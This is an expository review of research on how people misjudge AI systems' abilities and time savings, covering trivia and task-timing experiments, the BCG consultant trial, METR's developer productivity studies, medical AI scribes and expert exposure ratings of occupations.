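People who think of AI as having one general level of ability should expect it to be about equally good at different subjects. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, found evidence of this expectation in a January 2023 experiment. They asked 203 American online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. Two thirds of the workers then saw the real scores.

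On average, the workers who received no feedback estimated an AI partner's score at 3.0 questions out of 12 above their own, and a human partner's at only 0.8 above. The researchers had chosen AI systems with about the same accuracy as the human partners, so the difference came from what people believed about AI. With feedback, estimates moved towards the real scores over the first four to six sets and changed slowly after that. After all 16 sets, people still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate human partners. For the less accurate partners, the gap was about 0.2.

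Workers also expected an AI partner's scores in the four subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the real scores of both varied across subjects in nearly the same way. When a weak AI partner did worse than expected, workers lowered their estimates in all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low. They noticed some differences between subjects, and a statistical model with a separate ability for each subject fitted their estimates better than one with a single ability for all subjects. But by the last round, their estimates for the four subjects were still too close together.

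In contrast, Vafa and colleagues' participants mostly drew no conclusion from one question about another, but they had less evidence. A score on 12 questions is a stronger reason than a single answer to change one's mind about an unrelated subject. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalize between subjects they consider related, such as mathematics and physics, but not between subjects like mathematics and literature. Kelly and colleagues' results imply that people consider more subjects related when they judge an AI.

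The trivia experiment used language models built for answering questions, which are now far out of date. ChatGPT was only two months old at the time. A similarly high opinion of AI is common in later surveys. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, respondents compared AI's thinking ability with that of 13 well-known people and with their own. For every one except the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, more Americans rated AI better than worse. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are.

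### Expected and measured time savings

People can also misjudge how much an AI system helps them when its answers are correct. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 2,691 Americans and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The experiments used 24 tasks that take less than five minutes without help, such as adding 27 and 56, summarizing a short text or writing a thank-you message. Each type of task had an easier and a harder version.

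One group estimated how long the tasks would take them with and without AI. Another group did the tasks, with the method assigned at random.

| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was too small to distinguish from zero. People predicted their unaided time well but took twice as long with AI as they had expected. Over 1,000 such tasks, a department would expect to save more than 15 hours but, at the measured rate, would save about two.

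On the easier versions, people took 70 seconds with AI and 60 seconds without it. Most of the time with AI went on writing the prompt (49 seconds on average over all tasks) and reading the reply (38 seconds). A faster or more capable model would therefore help little with tasks this small unless it also reduced the typing and reading, for example by working inside the document the user already has open.

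One limit of the comparison is that everyone in the AI group had to use the chatbot at least once per task, even people who would have preferred not to. But in another of the three experiments, participants could choose whether to use it, and the researchers still found no significant time savings. Before comparing times, the researchers removed wrong and careless answers, which made up 4.7 percent of the answers without AI and 2.3 percent of those with it, so AI may have slightly improved the answers even where it saved no time. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and the results can't be generalized to work that takes hours, though software developers have also misjudged how much time AI saves them.

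People also underestimated how often they would use AI. Before the tasks, they said they would use it for 33 percent of them, but a separate group that was free to choose whether to use it did so for 47 percent. For the easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 20 and 38 percent.

A short spell of using AI made these errors worse. In the third experiment, participants did two tasks either with AI or alone, then chose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5 percent of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone. They also agreed less that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. This shift is small, was measured minutes later, and may partly reflect a habit of continuing with the same method. It does not show what months of use would do.

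Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, report a similar experiment with 1,237 people. Participants expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but it saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and none overall. Neither how often people used AI nor their score on a short questionnaire about their attitudes to AI predicted the size of their errors. Participants found the work less tiring with AI even when it took as long, which may be one reason they thought it was faster.

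People can also misjudge the quality of work they have done with AI. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes an experiment in which 246 people used AI on 20 logic problems from an American law-school admission test. They scored three points higher than people normally do but overestimated their own scores by four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. A manager who asks the most experienced users how well a tool works may therefore get a confident answer that is no more accurate than anyone else's.

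### Newer models and the case for projection

None of these experiments used a model from 2026, so their AI scores are out of date. Current models would solve nearly all of the school problems that ChatGPT 3.5 failed, so people who expect AI to do worse on problems that humans find harder would now underestimate it on the hard problems and be roughly right on the easy ones. The way people form their forecasts is less likely to change with each new model, but it could change as they gain experience, so Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating their survey over time.

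The closest later test of projection, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), asked people to predict what GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and other people would choose in economic games about risk, waiting and sharing money. Their predictions for the AI models leaned towards their own choices about as much as their predictions for other people did, but were less accurate than those predictions. This supports the idea that people use themselves as a guide to AI, even with models newer than ChatGPT 3.5. Because the study concerns choices rather than correct answers, it provides no evidence on whether people still predict AI's success at work tasks from how hard those tasks are for humans.

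Whether projection misleads depends on how closely AI difficulty follows human difficulty, which varies by task. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would make fewer systematic errors but would learn much more slowly. Where the two kinds of difficulty are strongly related, projection is a good shortcut.

Some recent evidence supports the shortcut. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and language models on everyday reasoning about causes and found that small changes of wording caused both to make errors. Across 22 categories of question, the accuracy of one open model, gemma-4-12b, correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy. This model matched people best but was right only 61 percent of the time, so stronger models may resemble people less. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts and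 language models predicted the results of scientific experiments, and the models did better on the questions that the experts considered easier and more feasible to predict. Specialists may therefore have a better basis for predicting AI performance from how hard they find questions in their own field than the public has for doing so in school mathematics.

AI models can fail on questions that most people answer correctly. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives an example from Japanese quizzes in which 67 percent of people correctly answered "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch". The elementary picture puzzles of Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind show that the best models of late 2026 still fail on easy tasks, though rarely. People who expect AI to find the same tasks easy as humans do will still be too confident on such tasks. Because the failures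 are now rarer, a few tries are less likely to reveal them.

### When people expect too little

Most of these experiments found that people expect too much of AI, but several also found that people sometimes expect too little. The participants who forecast ChatGPT's performance in mathematics underestimated it on hard problems, and the trivia players at first underestimated weak AI partners in mathematics and video games. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which consumers discounted an algorithm's advice on tasks they considered subjective, even where algorithms often did better than people. The field studies alone had more than 56,000 participants. An organization whose staff think this way may never propose AI for such tasks, and so won't have a failed project from which to learn of the error.

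A finding that people overestimate AI can also go out of date. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* reports that 79 percent of quiz respondents said AI can write basic software programs by itself, which the quiz marked as wrong. Current AI agents do write such programs, so that answer would now be correct, and someone who had learned the quiz's answer would underestimate AI. This problem affects the findings on errors about time and uneven abilities less, because the researchers compared people's estimates with results from the same AI systems at the time. Researchers would need new measurements to establish how large those errors are with today's systems.

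## Experiments with consultants and software developers

The volunteers in Yu and colleagues' experiments expected AI to save far more time on short tasks than it did. Professionals might judge better, since they know their own work and have more to lose from a mistake. Two groups of researchers have tested professionals on realistic work in their field. One gave management consultants a set of tasks that suited GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and a business case that did not. The other, at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked software developers to forecast how much time AI would save them, then measured the effect.

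### A shoe launch and a business case

The consulting experiment took place in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published the final results as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* in the journal Organization Science in March 2026.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They worked through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The other half worked on a business case with one correct answer. They used a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from staff interviews to advise the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth.

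Every consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to write good prompts. The consultants had reason to try hard because the firm told supervisors about the top fifth of performers, and the bottom 5 percent lost a form of recognition that counts towards bonuses.

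| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82 percent | 91 percent | 93 percent |
| Shoe tasks: time to reach the last one | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84.5 percent | 70.6 percent | 60 percent |
| Business case: time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
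| Business case: quality of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, AI improved everything the researchers measured. Across the two AI groups, consultants completed about 12 percent more tasks, reached the last one 25 percent sooner and scored about 32 percent higher for quality. When people trained in footwear design rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the quality gain was 12 to 14 percent. When three of them graded all 18 tasks, the gain was larger than in the original grading.

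On the business case, about 35 percent of recommendations were wrong with AI, averaged over the two AI groups, compared with about 16 percent without it. Consultants with AI also finished sooner. Dividing the time they saved by the increase in errors gives about 48 minutes for each additional wrong recommendation, which is too little to justify the errors if the client acts on the advice.

### The prompting overview

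The overview raised the quality of the shoe work by about 0.2 points out of 10 and made no clear difference to how many tasks people finished or how fast. On the business case, consultants who had seen the overview were right about 11 percentage points less often than those who had GPT-4 alone. A difference at least this large would turn up about 8 percent of the time if the overview had no effect, so this is only suggestive evidence that it did harm. The consultants who had seen it also spent less time on the case, and the evidence for that difference is stronger. There is no sign that the overview helped people notice that GPT-4's answer was wrong. An organization that teaches its staff to write better prompts shouldn't assume that they have also learned when to distrust the results.

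Wrong answers were also harder to recognize when consultants had used AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had consultants and business students grade how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without telling them which brand was correct. Even when a recommendation was wrong, the graders scored it roughly one and a half points out of ten higher if the consultant had used AI. A manager who reads only the final memo would therefore find mistakes made with AI more convincing than those made without it.

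### A task built to defeat the AI

The researchers and BCG staff designed the business case so that consultants could do well on it but GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance. They adapted it from a type of case that BCG uses in job interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Before the experiment, the researchers tried out several versions of both sets of tasks to make sure that each set was on the intended side of GPT-4's limits.

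The fall of 19 points therefore comes from one task, which the researchers picked because using AI on it would do damage. A firm cannot use that figure to estimate how often its staff will meet such tasks. If they made up one in 50 of a firm's cases, and results on the rest did not change, AI would lower the overall share of correct answers by less than half a point. If they made up half the cases, AI would lower it by nearly ten points. The shoe tasks are not a representative sample of consulting work either, because the researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 could produce useful answers to them from simple prompts.

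The business case shows that skilled people, working in their own field and with an incentive to get it right, often failed to notice that a task was beyond what GPT-4 could do reliably. They were free to ignore GPT-4 and do the analysis themselves. About 65 percent of those with AI still reached the right answer, so many of them must have corrected GPT-4's analysis or worked without it. The reported results cover correctness, time and quality of argument, but not how confident the consultants were in GPT-4's answer, so they can't be used to measure how well calibrated that confidence was.

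The failure was foreseeable, since the researchers found it themselves by giving GPT-4 draft cases whose answers they knew. An organization with finished cases could do the same before it lets staff use a model on new ones. The consultants saw the case only once, under time pressure, and most were early in their careers.

The phrase *jagged technological frontier* comes from this experiment. It was not in the researchers' preregistered plan, but it appeared in the first public version of their paper in September 2023. They define a task as inside the frontier if people do it better with AI than without, and outside if people do it worse. Most later uses of the phrase concern what AI does well or badly by itself. The two senses can differ when, for example, a model gives a wrong answer that every user spots at a glance, because the model has failed but the users are hardly worse off. Dell'Acqua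 and colleagues also point out that the frontier moves. A new model may bring any given task inside it. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the business case doesn't show what current models get wrong.

### Developers' forecasts

METR's trial comes closer to testing feasibility judgements, because the developers wrote down their expectations before they began. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who help maintain large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

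Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take them with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on the task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded how long they spent on each task, including any changes that reviewers requested. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

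Becker and colleagues also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result. The experts received a detailed description of the trial, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and they could earn $50 or more for an accurate answer.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the work | 24 percent less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20 percent less |
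| 34 economics experts | 39 percent less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38 percent less |
| Measured | 19 percent more |

According to the forecasts, work that took a developer 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it, but it took 119. The measurement is imprecise because the study had so few developers, and the confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent more time. Even the low end is a slowdown, so all four estimates in the table were wrong to show a speedup. The experts, who had the most general knowledge of AI or of productivity, were further off than the developers.

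The developers were much better at predicting roughly which tasks would take long than at predicting how much AI would contribute. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none). In the terms used for probabilities, their forecasts discriminated reasonably well between long and short tasks, but those for work with AI were badly calibrated.

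These correlations do not show whether the developers could tell which tasks AI would help with. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so researchers can only compare averages over groups of tasks and cannot measure the time saved on a single task. The developers also could not see how long a task they had finished with AI would have taken without it, which may be why weeks of experience barely changed their estimate of the time saved, from 24 to 20 percent.

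The developers could choose not to use AI, so the slowdown partly reflects their own choices. If they had known which tasks AI would slow down, they could have done those by hand and been no slower on average than without AI. Some said they used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment, but they slowed down about as much as the others. Others found work with AI less tiring and may have been willing to work more slowly for that reason. The developers still misjudged their speed, because they believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.

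### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI. They also knew their projects very well, and they slowed down most on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex. The AI tools lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors have. Finally, the tools' output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, most reported making major changes to clean up its code, and in the screen recordings they spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and correcting its output. The trial is too small to separate these causes, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single one.

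Several of these conditions favour people over AI, so the slowdown is weak evidence about new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial's main weaknesses as a measurement are its small size and its reliance on self-reported times. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34 percent longer. The researchers adjusted this to 19 percent because random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' forecasts.

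Other trials found that AI made developers faster. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarizes one in which 96 Google engineers did a complex task about 21 percent faster with AI, although the result became less statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other factors. Developers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial in which freelancers built a simple web server with or without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those with Copilot were 56 percent faster but estimated their gain at about 35 percent. The web server was a small, self-contained task of a kind common in AI training data, almost the opposite of METR's tasks. Since the error changes direction with the kind of work, a manager can't correct developers'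 estimates by subtracting a standard amount.

### The follow-up trial

AI tools improved quickly after the first trial, and METR began a second one in August 2025. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, who did more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero as well as savings large enough to matter to a software team.

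METR regards these figures as very weak evidence, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join for that reason. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

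This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves four of the 20 hours, or 20 percent. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. That is plausible, but it depends on developers having withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and the first trial gives reason to doubt that they know which tasks those are. The measured times are also less reliable because developers often did something else while an agent worked on a task, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

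An outside analysis of the data METR released offers a little evidence that developers could identify some of the tasks where AI would help. Overall, tasks took about 6 percent less time with AI. Tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour took 12 percent less time, and the rest took 5 percent less. But the analyst gave no margins of error, and chose the one-hour cut-off after trying other ways of dividing the tasks, partly because it seemed to produce a larger difference. Trying several divisions makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance.

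Even taken at face value, the 12 percent suggests that the developers' forecasts were too high. Saving an hour is a 12 percent saving only on a task that takes a little over eight hours, so unless these tasks were unusually long, developers expected to save a larger share of their time than they did. The same analyst tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers by assuming that half were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the data. This deliberately generous guess raised the estimated saving to 20 percent, but analyzing the tasks developers submitted cannot establish what happened on those they withheld.

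### What developers say about newer tools

The tools have changed again since the follow-up, and METR now relies more on other methods. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast. A threefold speed-up would cut the time for a task by two thirds, far more than either estimate from the follow-up trial. The survey covered different people and later tools, so this gap doesn't show that the survey is wrong. To METR's knowledge, only the 2025 trial has collected both survey answers and field measurements of the same quantity from the same people.

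Respondents gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2 times, when METR asked about the value of their work instead of its speed. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an afternoon that would have taken a week by hand but was not worth a week's work. Counting the whole week as time saved exaggerates the benefit. A firm that surveys its own staff should therefore ask what they produced that the firm would have been willing to pay for.

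METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that its employees knew about the earlier trial and lowered their estimates accordingly, which would make those estimates more accurate. The employees may also have lowered their estimates too much, or AI may help less with the work they do. If METR's preferred explanation is right, telling people how wrong earlier forecasts were could be an easy way to improve new ones, but the survey did not test this.

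Seven respondents put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could check published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The survey also had weaknesses, including a response rate of about 2 percent among people METR emailed.

METR (2026) also tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 transcripts of seven employees' sessions with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The resulting savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. This method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but the time without AI is again an estimate, this time made by a model.

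METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial in which every participant could use AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Because everyone was given the same task, participants couldn't withhold tasks they would rather do with AI. The trial measured how much the newer model added on that one task, but not how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

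There is even less public evidence about whole companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI has sped up research at the company, but Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most informative removed before publication. Readers therefore can't check much of the evidence behind METR's published general conclusions.

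### Doctors and designers

Doctors have a similar problem with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX Copilot, saved an average of five minutes per consultation. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, which Lobentanzer reviews, researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to use DAX, use a rival scribe called Nabla, or work as usual. DAX had no statistically significant effect on the time doctors spent on notes, and Nabla reduced it by 9.5 percent. Microsoft's figure is not exactly comparable, because it covers more of the doctor's work than the notes.

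The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If Nabla made no difference in the other visits, it saved nearly 30 percent of note-writing time when doctors used it. So a hospital can correctly estimate how much a tool will help per use and still be far off about the total if it misjudges how often staff will use it.

Lobentanzer also cites a study of 252 doctors, 86.5 percent of whom thought that a scribe had cut their documentation time. The savings they perceived had no overall relationship to changes in the time recorded by the computer system, so the hospital could not have relied on the doctors' own reports to identify who had gained most.

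*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* studied a single medical group. Computer records showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, while most doctors reported saving hours per week. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since the recorded saving adds up to just over an hour over five working days. The two figures also cover different things, because the doctors were describing their work on records outside clinic hours and the computer data came only from those who used the scribe most.

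These medical figures are vendors' claims or users' impressions after the fact. They show that the people involved overestimated the savings, but they don't show what the doctors would have predicted before they started. A hospital has to rely on such predictions when it decides whether to buy.

Effects can also vary widely within a small set of tasks. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomized trial of Figma Make, a tool that turns written instructions into designs. The tool cut the total time for three tasks by 27 percent but had no statistically significant effect on one of them. Lobentanzer cites a study of 5,172 customer support workers that found an average productivity gain of 15 percent. Most of the gain was among less experienced workers, and the quality of the most experienced workers' service sometimes fell. The average result from another organization's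 trial is therefore a weak basis for predicting how much a team will gain.

### From time saved to reliability

A trial of people working with AI measures what the combination achieves, and it is hard to work back from there to how often the AI is right. Suppose that someone checks every result and does the failed cases by hand, like the clerk with the grant applications. If prompting and checking take k hours, the work itself takes T hours by hand, and p is the AI's probability of success, the average time saved, as a share of T, is

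p − k/T.

METR's first trial found a 19 percent slowdown. If developers redo failed tasks from scratch, an AI system that succeeds on 40 percent of tasks would produce this slowdown when prompting and checking take 59 percent as long as the work itself. So would a system that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks when prompting and checking take 99 percent as long. The first system needs to be more reliable, while the second would benefit most from results that are quicker to check. Real developers usually repair flawed code instead of starting again, which makes it even harder to infer the success rate from the time they took.

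The share of suggestions that developers accept is no substitute for p either. A suggestion may cover only a few lines of a much larger task, and developers in METR's trial often rewrote what they had accepted. Becker and colleagues mention early results from a more direct test, in which agents attempted some of the trial's tasks by themselves. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core function right but left out documentation or tests that the project required. Their code might satisfy a developer who wants a first draft, but the project would not accept it.

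The consulting results also don't measure how reliable GPT-4 was on its own. Of the consultants who used AI, 65 percent solved the business case, but this was not the model's accuracy, because the researchers had chosen a case where GPT-4's straightforward answer was wrong. On the shoe tasks, average quality rose from 4.4 to nearly 6 out of 10, which doesn't show what share of GPT-4's drafts a client would have accepted unedited.

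Faster work can also be less reliable. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of software work at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. The extra work for colleagues offset some of the time developers saved, so the gain in finished software was smaller than the gain in coding. A firm that measures only the time developers spend coding will overestimate the benefit. The extra revisions may mean that the code was worse, or that reviewers were more suspicious of code written with AI.

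Developers often blame unreliable output for lost time. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of AI, 49 percent of the 67 substantive answers about lost time described wrong or low-quality results, and 18 percent mentioned the time spent checking them. But 24 percent described problems unrelated to the model, such as setup, passwords and usage limits.

Scoring an AI system's output directly can reveal failures that a time study would miss. The Epic Sepsis Model, an older prediction system used in many American hospitals, warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer reported an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.83. Lobentanzer cites an independent test on more than 38,000 hospital stays that found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the system missed two thirds of the patients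 with sepsis. A study of how quickly nurses handled alerts would not have counted those patients, because the system raised no alert for them.

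## Expert ratings of AI-suitable tasks and forecasts of AI progress

Economics and machine-learning experts predicted the result of METR's developer trial less accurately than the developers themselves did. Those predictions were about one experiment, but most expert opinion about AI at work is more general. Some of it consists of *exposure ratings*, which are judgements of how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Most of the rest is forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a certain date. An organization that has not yet tested AI on its own work may have little other evidence.

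### How experts rate tasks

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated which American occupations computers could take over. They had experts' labels for a sample of occupations and trained a statistical model to extend those labels to the rest. Such a model can estimate how the experts would have labeled other occupations, but it can't correct their mistakes, because it was trained on their opinions and not on the results of attempts to automate the work.

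Ten years later, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks instead of whole occupations. They used O\*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks in about a thousand occupations. For each task, raters judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a worker needs without lowering quality.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E0 | AI would not halve the time, or would make the result worse |
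| E1 | A language model alone could halve the time |
| E2 | A language model could halve the time with additional software built around it |
| E3 | The system would also need to work with images |

The researchers then combined the ratings for each occupation. Suppose three of an occupation's 20 tasks are rated E1, seven E2 and ten E0. The occupation's exposure is 15 percent if only E1 tasks count and 50 percent if E2 tasks count fully. A common compromise, called beta, gives E2 tasks half weight, for an exposure of 32.5 percent.

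The best-known estimate, that about 19 percent of American workers could see at least half of their tasks affected, depends heavily on software that did not yet exist. According to the human ratings, only 3 percent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone. With additional software and other kinds of AI, up to 49 percent of workers had at least half exposed.

People and GPT-4 both rated the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues report that the two agreed about as well as GPT-4's own ratings agreed with each other. However, they had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to match a sample of their own ratings, which accounts for some of the agreement. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, so many of them were rating work they had never done.

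### Halving the time and getting it right

Exposure ratings are about possible time savings, which are only loosely related to reliability. When someone checks every result and redoes the failures, the fraction of time saved is p − k/T, where p is the AI's success rate, k is the time spent prompting and checking, and T is the time the task takes by hand. The AI therefore saves at least half the time only if p exceeds k/T by at least 0.5.

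A system that succeeds on only 60 percent of cases can meet this standard if prompting it and checking its output take no more than a tenth of the time needed to do the work by hand. A system that succeeds on 95 percent of cases falls short if prompting and checking take half that time. A task can therefore be correctly rated "exposed" even if the AI gets two in five cases wrong, so a department that wants to use AI without review needs a different rating.

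Eloundou and colleagues describe exposure as an estimate of technical capacity that guarantees neither higher productivity nor automation. They also warn that the ratings would lose most of their validity if a list of separate tasks poorly described how people do their jobs. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, found that these warnings often get lost when others use the scores. Policy analyses still rely on ratings from 2023, which describe AI systems that are long out of date.

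### Agreement between raters

Exposure measures can correlate strongly across all occupations but much less strongly when physical tasks are excluded. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) introduced a measure based on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI through trial and reward. Three AI models used it to rate nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks. Across 894 occupations, the correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' beta scores was between 0.91 and 0.92, depending on the model. Excluding tasks that need physical work lowered it to between 0.38 and 0.43.

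Much of the agreement therefore comes from both measures giving roofers low scores and accountants high ones. Each measure accounts for about 84 percent of the variation in the other across all tasks, but less than 20 percent when physical tasks are excluded (these figures are the squared correlations). The two measures define exposure differently, so the low figure doesn't show that either is wrong. But an organization choosing among desk-based projects already knows that none of them is physical work, so the ratings offer it much less guidance than the higher correlation suggests.

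Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and others in which three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, reapplied the 2023 rating scale. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6, and their ratings differed most for supervisors and for occupations that combine mental and physical work. Progress in AI can explain why new ratings are higher than old ones, but not why ratings from models of about the same age differ this much for the same tasks.

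### AI models as raters for government

The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organization, used an AI model to rate tasks for its 2024 estimate of how much public-sector work AI could automate. The method is attractive because a model can rate thousands of tasks in a few hours and rate them again when AI improves. The main objection is that the model rates each task from a short description, without attempting it, and its ratings largely reflect what people have written about AI and work.

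A later study of British jobs found that such estimates can depend heavily on the choice of model. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) had nine AI models rate 1,100 task-occupation pairs and combined the ratings into a score for each job. The models largely agreed on the order, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model.

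The models might discriminate equally well, but at most one can be well calibrated, and the ratings don't show which one. A government can justify using such ratings to decide where to look first, because the order changes little from model to model, but an estimate of total savings is reliable only if the ratings' overall level is right. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should at least repeat the rating with several models and report the range, as Yin and colleagues recommend for exposure research.

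Human ratings are also opinions, but people who rate tasks in their own occupation know what the one-line description leaves out. A model that rates tasks from the description alone lacks such information, for example how often a caseworker receives an application with pages missing.

### Ratings and actual use

Records of AI use are an imperfect test of the ratings. If the ratings are right, people should use AI more for highly rated tasks, and several researchers have matched conversations with Microsoft's and Anthropic's chatbots to occupational tasks. But as *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out, people may do a suitable task by hand because they have no access to AI, because connecting it to other systems costs too much, or because there is little demand for the work. Records from one chatbot also cover only that chatbot's users.

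Records of AI use can also overstate how suitable a task is. Volunteers in Yu and colleagues' experiments often chose AI for easy tasks on which it saved no time, so a record of their conversations would have made those tasks look suitable.

Some usage measures aren't independent of the ratings. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory's "observed exposure" score counts tasks that people do with Anthropic's Claude and that Eloundou and colleagues had already rated as feasible. Comparing the score with the ratings can show which feasible-looking tasks people don't use Claude for, but not which tasks the raters wrongly ruled out. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) similarly objects that a score mixing ratings with records of use isn't independent evidence that workers have adopted AI.

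Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings may be too high for some occupations. For *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), three openly available models looked up evidence about AI's abilities before rating each task. Among occupations in which people use Claude a lot, their scores were consistently lower than the 2023 ratings for data entry keyers, information security analysts and software testers. The researchers attribute the gap to things that a task description omits, such as how the work fits with other systems and how thoroughly someone must verify it. For market research analysts, the new scores were as high or higher.

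The explanation is plausible, particularly for security analysts, whose rare mistakes can do great damage. But AI models produced the lower scores, and people in these occupations use Claude heavily. The comparison therefore identifies disagreements worth investigating but does not prove any errors.

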